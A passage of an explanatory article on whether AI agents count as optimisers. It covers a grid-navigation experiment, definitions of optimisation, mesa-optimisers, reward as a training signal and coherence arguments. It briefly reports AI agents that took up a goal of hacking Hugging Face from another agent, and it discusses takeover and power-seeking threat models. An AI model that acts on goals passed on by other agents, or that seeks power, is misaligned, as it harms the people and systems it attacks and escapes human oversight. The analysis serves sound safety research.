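# Whether AI agents can be described as optimisers, and what follows if they can

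## What it means to call an AI agent an optimiser

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and acts in it. Most present-day agents are language models that other software connects to tools such as a web browser. A language model is a program that learned to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Other agents are neural networks that play games. Researchers and engineers commonly describe agents as optimisers, saying that an agent "maximises its score", "searches for a solution" or "pursues a goal". In this broad sense, an optimising description is any account of a system as moving towards the best value of some quantity. Some people use these descriptions as loose figures of speech, while others use them to make a precise claim about what happens inside a network.

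A small experiment shows how far apart these can lie. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, put GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, in charge of a marker on a square grid between 7 and 15 cells wide. Walls filled some of the cells, and one cell was the goal. The model received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose one move at a time: up, down, left or right. Someone who watched it arrive could make three statements:

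- It reaches the square.
- It acts as if it wanted the square.
- It computes a route to the square.

"It reaches the square" describes only an outcome, and would also be true of a ball that rolled down a chute into the same cell. "It acts as if it wanted the square" adds that the agent would still have gone round the walls if they had been elsewhere. "It computes a route" is a claim about the inside of the network, where something would have to represent the goal and the paths that lead to it. An agent could reach the square by luck, or go round every wall by habit without representing a route.

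### Policy, utility and two readings

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives an agent's action in each situation. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. When an agent sees only part of its surroundings, a single observation may not give it enough information, so *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, writes π(a | h), where h is everything the agent has seen and done so far. The definition does not include goals, so a table with one move for every cell of every grid would be a policy.

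A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those that an observer takes the agent to prefer. For the grid, arrival could count 1 and failure 0, with a tenth off the value for every move. Arrival after six moves is then worth 0.9⁶, about 0.53, and arrival after eight about 0.43, so an agent that maximises this quantity takes a shortest route. When chance plays a part, the agent has to maximise an average. In Levine's notation it picks the policy π with the highest value of

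E[u(τ)], averaged over τ ∼ Q_π,

where τ is a whole course of events, u(τ) its utility, and Q_π the probabilities that the agent's own model of the world gives to each course of events under that policy. The agent's own model may be wrong. Levine's example is a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the destination: it can choose perfectly by its own lights and still set the pizza down in traffic.

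On the behavioural reading, "it optimises X" means only that X predicts what the system does. Arghal and colleagues tested their agent this way by computing the best moves with A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, and counting how many of the agent's moves matched. Levine defends the practice using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which is the strategy of predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Levine grants that calculators and compilers have no goals of their own, but finds the stance increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, for example, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) records a critic's reply that talking about agents "as if" they had intentions may be a useful heuristic about what are really just mechanistic devices. This reply is compatible with the behavioural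 reading, which claims only that such talk is useful for prediction.

On the mechanistic reading, "it optimises X" means that something inside the system represents X and selects actions by it. The critic's reply has force against this reading, and showing that the system's moves closely match the best ones does not answer it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which deals with deception by language models, takes its standard from the philosopher Donald Davidson. He distinguished a reason that merely makes sense of an action from the reason for which someone acted, which must have helped to cause the action. Likewise, researchers who attribute an objective to a model need causal evidence that the objective organises the model's behaviour. Even with that evidence, it remains unclear whether the objective is the model's own, because the same behaviour also fits an explanation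 in which the objective comes entirely from outside. The grid agent got its goal from a prompt. In a July 2026 incident that Levine describes, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after getting it from another AI agent.

### Training and the trained network

The procedure that trains a network is certainly an optimiser, but whether the trained network itself optimises anything is a separate question. In training, engineers choose a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out whether a small increase in each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and from then on the network only turns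 inputs into outputs.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what training optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. Gradient descent tunes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier does not generally optimise anything when it labels a photograph. A network could, however, learn to run its own planning algorithm, and the paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. No programmer would have written down its objective. In the paper's example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door during training happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently head for either the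 doors or the red objects.

The two processes are easy to confuse in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward. A standard textbook defines the method as learning how to act so as to maximise the reward. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this definition misleads people about the trained agent. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that came just before it, which were about spotting and carrying rubbish. The procedure doesn't require the robot to think about the button. Turner also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything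 that goes along with reward, such as reaching the goal or reaching the only red object.

Turner allows in the essay that reward can become an agent's target. In 2025 he added that a language model has already been trained on so much text that it may well have reward-related thoughts early on, which further training could strengthen. He considers the question empirical. Levine also claims only that agents often fail to adopt the reward function as their effective utility, especially when the conditions of use differ from those of training.

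*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that a model which must give good outputs for many different inputs may do better by searching for an answer than by memorising one for each case. Training could therefore produce internal search that nobody asked for, even when the only task is to predict the next word.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The model reads part of the text and gives a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually appear in a text x gives a probability s(x) for the whole text. Training lowers the average of −log s(x), the model's "surprise", over a large body of human writing. The resulting base model continues texts. Further training turns it into a chat assistant that follows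 instructions and gives answers people prefer. In the past few years, developers have added reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks, where a program can check the answer and assign the reward.

A chat assistant replies and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model writes a command. The program runs the command and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to write the next command. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or hits a limit. In the grid, the only tool is a move. The agent's policy is a property of the whole system, including the prompt and tools, because the same weights can produce quite different actions with a different prompt.

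It is debatable at which of these stages an optimiser might appear. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hot Mess of AI* that language models before reinforcement learning are dynamical systems, not optimisers. Each stretch of text leads to the next, and the model needs deliberate training to pursue a fixed objective steadily. This claim and the one in *Deep Learning for Physicists* can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a network might search for a good next sentence without pursuing a consistent objective over a task of a hundred steps.

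### Four inferences

People who call an agent an optimiser usually want to draw further conclusions about it. These are of four kinds: predictions about its behaviour in familiar situations, predictions about its behaviour in new situations, claims about its internal mechanism, and claims about its further goals. The grid agent provides an example of each.

*Prediction in familiar situations* means predicting what the agent will do in situations like those the observer has already seen. If the agent takes shortest routes on some grids, it should take them on similar grids. Arghal and colleagues found that 97.3% of the agent's moves were optimal on grids 7 cells wide and 78.7% on grids 15 cells wide. All of its moves were optimal on grids without obstacles, compared with 66.6% on dense mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no statistically significant difference.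 "It takes a shortest route" therefore predicts the agent's moves well on small open grids but only moderately well on mazes. The suboptimal moves do not show that the agent lacked the goal, since it may only have lacked the skill.

*Prediction in new situations* requires the description to hold after a relevant change. Levine gives the example of a thermostat that someone disconnects from a heater and wires to an air conditioner. When the temperature drops, the thermostat now turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. The description "It keeps the room at 20 degrees", which had been accurate for years, no longer predicts what happens.

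The experimenters changed the grid agent's task by adding a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. On another grid, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs, although a utility function that counts only arrival and number of moves would rate both routes equally. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

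*Claims about internal mechanism* are claims that the network contains a goal, a map or a plan, and uses it. The same team looked for these by training probes, small classifiers that recover a piece of information from a network's internal activations. One probe labelled about 70% of cells correctly and placed the goal in roughly the right area, though with blurred edges. Another predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, against 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases from activations recorded before the reasoning, against about 0.1% for guessing.

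On average, 57.9% of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map that the probe had recovered, which suggests that the agent has an inaccurate map but can navigate by it. Some of that agreement will be chance, since in open ground two of the four directions often lead closer to a goal.

A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. The team therefore replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choice of moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain places in the text. They describe the causal link as an open challenge.

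*Claims about further goals* are inferences from one aim to others that would serve it. If we know that the agent is trying to reach the square and that a locked door is in the way, we can infer that it will go for the key. Similar reasoning leads to the claim that an agent with almost any ambitious goal will try to acquire money, computing power or influence, because these help with so much else. Thorstad disputes that step in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The agent also fetched the key when it was useless, so some of its key-fetching evidently had another source. Someone who had watched only the grids with a locked door would have missed this and explained all the key-fetching as a means of reaching the square.

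### Why the description matters

Many arguments about AI risk start from the premise that capable agents optimise. In one familiar scenario, a superhuman system seizes power while pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Hägele and colleagues point out that this requires the system both to have the wrong objective and to remain a coherent optimiser over a long time. Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, challenges the premise in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the usual argument rests on an unstated assumption that a model pursues a single narrow goal in a clean, calculating way, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models take on a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text. His own worry is more modest. Models behave strangely for many reasons, and he expects some of this behaviour to be persistent, focused and destructive,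 whatever its cause.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) limits its argument about optimisation to systems whose consequential behaviour an objective-directed model usefully describes, and lists misuse, unreliable execution and organisational failure as other routes to harm. The choice of description affects how people respond when an agent goes wrong. An operator who suspects that the agent is steadily pursuing the wrong goal will look for a direction common to all its failures, and will expect it to find another way to reach that goal if one is blocked. If the failures are merely inconsistent, it makes more sense to run the task several times and compare the results. Hägele and colleagues found that this reduced the scatter in a model's answers but did not correct any consistent error.

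## Definitions by outcome and definitions by internal search

People have tried to make both readings of "it optimises X" precise. Definitions by outcome, which suit the behavioural reading, classify a system by where it ends up and how reliably it gets there. Definitions by internal search, which suit the mechanistic reading, classify it by the computation that picks its actions. The two kinds of definition agree about many systems but disagree about a growing tree and a network that has memorised good moves.

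### Purpose as feedback

Definitions by outcome are older than AI. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that act to reduce the gap between the current state and a goal.

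In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) propose studying objects by their inputs and outputs, leaving aside their internal structure. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition. They admit that this is vague, and tighten it with the engineering concept of negative feedback, in which an object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose in this sense, because signals from the target keep correcting its course. A clock has no such purpose, even though its makers had one and its movement is orderly, because there is no final state that it moves towards.

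A system can have feedback and still miss its goal. Suppose a machine steers towards a moving light and overshoots. It receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and swings more and more widely. The paper compares this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake harder as they bring a glass of water to their lips.

A frog striking at a fly is a harder case, because the movement is over before signals from its eyes can correct it. Rosenblueth and colleagues list this as purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Both claims can be true only if seeing the fly before the strike is enough to meet that requirement. The same difficulty comes up below with programs that compute their answer in one step.

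Feedback also does not explain where the goal comes from. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) observes that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once a target is active, but not which of several possible targets becomes active. For example, an AI assistant with five unfinished tasks needs something other than feedback to choose among them.

### How small a target the system hits

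Feedback gives no measure of how much optimisation has taken place. Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed one. An observer ranks all the possible outcomes by the system's preferences, counts those at least as good as the one that came about, and computes

optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good).

The result is measured in bits. If only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the actual one, the result is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of the second best of eight outcomes, which carries 2 bits because two of the eight, or 1 in 4, are at least as good. When some outcomes are more likely than others, the observer replaces the count with the probability of doing at least this well without an optimiser.

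The measure depends on the size of the target, which may not reflect how hard the target is to hit. Suppose the goal on an open grid lies three cells to the right and three cells up. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of six moves, 20 end on the goal, so arriving in six moves scores about 7.7 bits. If the goal lies six cells straight ahead, only one sequence reaches it, so arriving scores 12 bits, even though walking in a straight line is no harder.

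A reader made this objection with a more extreme pair of tasks. In the first, a program must output ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. In the second, the ten million digits must play as a pleasant song. Far more outputs are acceptable, so success counts as fewer bits, although the program is much harder to write. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only try strings at random and check whether each one passed. He said it looks easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it. He treats the impressiveness of a solution as a separate and more complicated quantity.

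The number of bits also depends on the starting probabilities. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and thought that finding the right starting probabilities was most of the problem. Another objected that an observer who understood a system completely would never be surprised by it, so nothing would count as an optimiser. The reply was that the measure gives the surprise an observer would feel if they assumed no optimiser was present, whatever they actually believe.

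Yudkowsky's measure is also limited because it uses only a ranking. The second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by using utilities, but a utility function has no natural zero or unit, so a sensible measure must not change when someone shifts or rescales the numbers. Measuring every utility from the worst outcome meets this requirement, but the score then changes if someone adds a terrible but impossible outcome to the list.

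### Flint's optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) considers how a system responds to interference rather than how improbable its result is. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations, the *target set*, from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*. The system must keep this tendency despite disturbances along the way, called *perturbations*. A configuration is an arrangement of everything in the system, including whatever is doing the optimising.

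His first example is a program that calculates the square root of two by looking for the x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), and the program repeatedly moves its estimate a little way downhill. If each move is 0.1 times the slope, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.4, then 1.4224, then 1.4092, and the estimates approach 1.4142. If someone interrupts the program and overwrites the estimate with 0.5, the next four estimates are 0.85, 1.284, 1.464 and 1.380, and the program still reaches the same answer. Most software doesn't recover like this. Overwriting an important variable in a web server while it handles a request will probably crash it or produce the wrong page.

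The program does not recover from every estimate that the computer can store, so the basin for this function is smaller than Flint's, which includes them all. At exactly 0 the slope is zero, so the estimate never moves. An estimate of −1 leads to the negative root, and with steps of this size an estimate of 3 leads to wider and wider swings.

A ball in a valley also fits the definition, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even after a push. Billiard balls in motion do not, because if someone moves one, they all come to rest in a different arrangement and nothing draws them back to the old one. A tree fits the definition well. It grows from a seed or sapling towards one of many full-grown shapes, keeps growing if someone cuts off a branch, and can even sprout a new trunk from its stump.

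Flint compares such systems along three dimensions. One is *robustness*, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. A barrier across the valley stops the ball, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift the ball over the barrier, so the system with the robot is more robust. In Flint's view, optimisation is a matter of degree.

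*Duality* is how far an observer can separate the part that does the optimising from the part that it changes. When a robot moves a vase, the two parts are easy to separate. Disturbing them also has different effects, since the robot can cope if someone shifts the vase but perhaps not if someone cuts one of its wires. A tree has no such division. Even its DNA is not a separate optimiser, because DNA does nothing without the cell around it, and altering the DNA of one cell has little effect on how the tree grows.

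A system is *retargetable* if a microscopic change could give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot carry the vase to another room, but no comparably small change would make the ball roll somewhere else. Making a tree grow differently shaped leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

By these standards, a language-model agent is unusually easy to retarget, because a new sentence in its prompt can give it a new goal. It also runs in a loop, which gives it a chance to recover from disruptions. If someone deletes a file the agent has just written, the next command may return an error, which the agent can read and act on. A model that has to produce its whole answer at once is more like the frog, because it gets no such feedback to correct itself with.

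### Objections to Flint's definition

In the discussion under the essay, one reviewer objected that the target set is what mathematicians call an *attractor*, a state or set of states to which a system returns from many starting points. The requirement about disturbances then seems redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin only gives it a new starting point. Flint describes the two concepts as very close. The requirement still matters if the disturbance changes something that the observer left out of the description, for example by putting a barrier across the valley. *Defining optimization* notes that no formal definition is generally accepted. It willingly counts attractors as optimisers, but calls them boring ones and regards agents as the more interesting class.

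A more damaging objection is that an observer can make a trivial system look like a powerful optimiser by changing the choice of configurations. The observer can add any number of irrelevant variables to the system's description and stipulate that they all go to zero after each step. The basin then becomes as large as the observer likes while the target set stays the same size. The reader who raised this objection suggested requiring the simplest description, but doubted that two observers would always agree on which description was simplest.

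Whether something is an optimising system also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Flint says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. Another reader pointed out that if the target is "wreckage on the surface of the Earth", the satellite behaves like the ball in the valley, since the thin air at that height gradually drags it down. A satellite with thrusters that correct its orbit is an optimising system whose target is the orbit, but only if the thrusters are counted as part of the system rather than as a disturbance. Testing a claim that an agent is an optimising system therefore requires specifying the target, the configurations and the boundary.

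The definition may also be too narrow. A program can minimise some functions in one step, by working out a formula for the slope and solving for the point where it is zero. Such a program seems to be a clear case of an optimiser, yet, like the frog, it does not correct itself on the way to its target, because it has no running estimate that could recover from a disturbance. Someone replied that the starting point could be the initial state of the computer. The objector answered that Flint needs the target set to lie inside the basin, but the computer's starting states may not overlap with the states in which it holds the answer.

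Some goals have no suitable target set. A person who wants to travel as fast as possible would always prefer to go faster, so there is no set of final states to reach. In another reader's example, a highly capable AI has the goal of keeping a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and drops that goal once someone disturbs the pieces. The target set and the basin are the same, so the AI does not meet the definition. Several readers proposed replacing the target set with a utility function, which would cover both cases.

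A black hole seems to meet Flint's definition. If a large one sits in the middle of a galaxy, then from many starting arrangements the system moves towards having a very large black hole there. Flint's scheme can distinguish this from a robot by retargetability, because no small change would make the black hole collect matter somewhere else. But his definition doesn't require retargetability, so someone who uses "optimiser" to mean something like an agent would have to add it.

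### The bottle cap and the liver

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan wanted a definition of optimisers based on their internal workings. He worried that someone might train and deploy a network without knowing that it had learned to run an optimiser of its own. Ideally, a programmer could detect this by examining the algorithm without running it.

Filan gave two counterexamples to definitions that compare the world with how it would be if the system were absent or did something random. One is a bottle cap. Water stays in a bottle much more reliably with a cap than without one, so by such a definition the cap optimises for water staying in the bottle. Filan says that it is only a rigid object, designed by someone who was optimising for that. He credits much of the example to Abram Demski, and admits that Yudkowsky has an answer to it, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler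 description of the cap than "an optimiser".

Filan's liver is harder to dismiss, because it is complicated and has no such simple description. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, hardly anything else it could do would make him much richer. By the comparison, it optimises his bank balance. Filan explains the connection without saying the liver has that goal. Evolution selected for organisms that reproduce, the liver helps keep one of them alive, and a living person can earn money.

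Flint answers each case differently. In the bottle case, the water starts inside and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. But one of his readers imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, water vapour would slowly collect in the bottle, so this cap would pass Flint's test despite being as inert as an ordinary one.

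Flint thinks that asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting, because only the whole system, including the person and the economy, is an optimising system. Filan replied that the liver clearly does optimise something, because it keeps conditions in the body steady, but that he was asking whether it optimises *income*. An outcome can depend heavily on a part that does not optimise for it. Likewise, if removing one component of an AI agent's network ruins the agent's score, the score depends on that component, but the component may do something as general as reading the text.

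### Optimisation as internal search

Hubinger and colleagues discussed the bottle cap and gave the kind of definition Filan had asked for. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through settings of a network's weights and scores them by the loss. A program that compares possible routes also qualifies. The bottle cap doesn't qualify, however well it keeps the water in, because it doesn't search.

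The definition also separates a system's *behavioural objective*, which its behaviour appears to serve, from its *mesa-objective*, which its internal search uses. A system that runs no search has no mesa-objective. The paper says that even a brick arguably has a behavioural objective, though not an interesting one.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is not fully precise. They also assume that internal search is enough to produce coherent objectives, though they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Whether language models count as optimisers depends on how strictly the definition is read. On a loose reading, picking a likely next token is a search over tokens with probability as the score, so every language model is an optimiser. A stricter reader would object that the probability is only the network's output. To show that the network itself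 searches, a researcher would have to find candidates and scores at an earlier stage of the computation.

Training can produce a good player with or without search. In noughts and crosses, a few simple rules are enough for perfect play, so search is unnecessary. Go and chess have far too many positions for simple rules to be enough, and at the time of the paper the best programs used hand-coded search.

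Hubinger and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple model. Suppose an agent faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total of P bits of optimisation to spend. It can build a network that does x bits of searching whenever it acts, at a cost of f(x), and divide the rest among the N situations as ready-made habits. Each situation then receives

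(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. As long as the budget lasts, this is greatest where f′(x) = N, so it pays to add searching ability until one more bit of it would cost N bits of training. If f(x) were 10x², for instance, the best x would be 1 for 20 kinds of situation and 10 for 200. More variety favours search, because a habit helps in one situation and search helps in all of them. The authors call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Real situations overlap, for one thing, so a habit learned in one is often useful in another. They also expect that a training process which penalises slow computation would favour habits over search.

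### Reward as an outcome and as an objective

Turner's claim that reward is not the optimisation target depends on the same distinction. An agent that reliably collects high reward optimises reward under an outcome definition, but if nothing inside it represents reward, it does not optimise reward under an internal-search definition. Turner's rubbish-collecting robot could reliably collect high reward without representing it.

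Some agents do search for reward. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent that looks ahead through a tree of possible future states to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Its designers built this search in. The agent compares its actions by predicted reward, so "it optimises reward" is true of it on the mechanistic reading too, at least if reward means the agent's own estimate. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar procedure by itself. Turner allows for such agents and argues only against inferring "the agent seeks reward" from "training rewarded this".

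### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies Flint's definition and the definition by internal search to the same systems, including a few that the original works do not discuss.

| System | Optimising system by Flint's definition? | Optimiser by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root program with a running estimate | Yes | Yes |
| One-step algebraic solver | Doubtful, as it has no estimate that could recover | Doubtful, as it need not compare candidates |
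| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | No |
| Billiard balls in motion | No | No |
| Growing tree | Yes | No |
| Ordinary bottle cap | No | No |
| Network that has memorised good moves | Yes, in the positions it covers | No |
| Game program that searches ahead and plays well | Yes | Yes |
| Planning program with no way to act | No | Yes |

The planning program is the opposite case to the tree, because it may find excellent plans but nothing in the world moves towards them. A commenter raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky's measure, under which a brilliant AI that could only think would get no credit.

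The network with memorised moves matters most for AI agents, because it can behave exactly like a program that searches. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so a network could store the best move for each one. If someone rearranged the pieces mid-game, it would still play the best move, so it would pass any test of robustness that used legal positions. Yet Hubinger and colleagues say that a table which learns each output separately can never be a mesa-optimiser. In chess, no network could store a move for every position, so one that had only memorised moves would eventually meet a position it had not stored. A program that searches could still work out a move there. Good play in unfamiliar positions is therefore evidence against pure memorisation, although general rules of thumb could also explain it.

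Retargeting gives a more direct test. Reversing the sign of the search program's scores would make the same search look for the worst moves. Making the memorised table play to lose would require rewriting nearly every entry. So if a small change inside a network redirects all its play towards a new goal, that is evidence that the network searches. It isn't proof, because the network could have memorised one table for winning and another for losing, with a switch between them. To rule that out, researchers have to test goals for which the network could not have memorised a table during training, or find the candidate moves and their scores inside the network, as some have tried to do with game-playing networks.

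## Why some utility function fits any behaviour

A robot twitches its left or right arm once a second, choosing the arm at random. After ten seconds it has produced one of 1,024 possible sequences. An observer can then write down a utility function that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other 1,023. The robot got the highest possible utility, so its behaviour fits the description "it maximises this function". By Yudkowsky's measure, it achieved 10 bits of optimisation.

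The same trick works for anything an agent might do. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. If the observer knows the agent's whole policy, and the policy involves no chance, a similar function covers situations that have not come up yet:

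U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 if it does not.

If a wrong move could make the task last longer, an agent might give up a point now to collect more later. To prevent this, the function must also give no points for any step after the agent first departs from the policy.

Both functions are redescriptions, which means they restate behaviour in other terms and give the observer no new predictions. The first does not predict the robot's eleventh twitch, because the observer could extend the winning sequence with either arm. The second predicts future actions only because the observer copied them from the policy.

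### What the expected-utility theorem proves

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction against a common argument about advanced AI. According to *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021), the argument's conclusion is that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This conclusion is based on coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses out by its own standards.

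Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one they like better. Starting with an apple, they pay for a cherry, then for a banana, then for an apple. They now have the fruit they started with and three cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump. A highly capable agent would presumably fix this weakness and so, the argument goes, end up maximising expected utility.

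The last step relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, such as a 30% chance of an apple and a 70% chance of a cherry, and it requires four things of them:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
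- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them it prefers.

An agent that meets these conditions has a utility function and always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. An observer can find the function by experiment, after assigning the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a banana for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, a banana has a utility of 0.7.

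The theorem does not define what counts as an outcome. The trader's preferences are inconsistent if outcomes are the fruit and money in hand at the end, but if outcomes are whole histories, the trader may just like a history with three trades in it. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace imagines an airline boasting to a customer that it has money-pumped them. A passenger with a return ticket has paid to end up where they started, but does not mind, because they wanted the trip. The twitching robot might likewise prefer histories in which it twitches.

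The reply *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* condenses Shah's argument into two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The reply calls this argument technically sound but says the argument misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace likewise argues that coherence arguments push agents towards goal-directed behaviour.

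Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents, but he denies that the theorem shows this. Some defenders of the original argument say that reinforcement learning usually rewards later outcomes, so it tends to weed out strategies that run in circles, along with any preference for circular histories. This is a good reason to expect agents that care about outcomes, but it depends on how developers train them, so it needs to be checked for each kind of agent.

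The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, goes further than Shah in *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley looks for a theorem stating that agents that can't be represented as expected-utility maximisers are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and concludes that none exists. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

The argument does not show that an agent's preferences must be complete. Suppose an agent has no settled preference between a week in Rome and a week in Oslo, and adding ten euros to the Rome trip does not create one. The agent could swap Rome and ten euros for Oslo, then swap Oslo for Rome alone, and so lose ten euros. It can avoid this loss by refusing any option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Its preferences would still be incomplete, so no single utility function would represent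 them.

One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the theorems it discusses are real and that its case against completeness needed to be more compelling. Another objected to its narrow definition of "coherence theorem". On a looser definition, a coherence theorem only has to show that an agent which avoids some specified kind of self-defeating behaviour has some specified kind of consistency. Whichever definition is better, Shah's point still holds, because even an agent with complete preferences may have those preferences over whole histories.

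### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Engineers meet the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's behaviour a reward function that would explain it. The method is useful for tasks such as driving, where even a cooperative person may struggle to say exactly what they are aiming for.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 and proved an exact test for candidate rewards, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate. Suppose the environment has a finite number of states, and R lists the reward for arriving at each. A policy π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

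(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π is a table of the probabilities of reaching each next state when the agent follows its policy, and P_a is the same table for when it takes action a instead. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the expected total discounted reward from each state under the agent's policy. The inequality therefore means that the agent would not gain in any state by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

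If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and every policy passes, because no policy earns more than any other. Further observation cannot rule out this reward. Amin and Singh also point out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in any environment, because only the units and the starting point differ. They treat both problems as superficial. The more important problem is that two rewards can both make the observed behaviour optimal but have different consequences in other environments.

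The test assumes that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They explain behaviour by a reward function R together with a *planner* p, a rule that turns rewards into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Any reward function then fits the observed policy, because the planner could be one that ignores rewards and always produces π.

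A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and find that three absurd explanations do very well:

- The planner ignores rewards, and every reward is zero.
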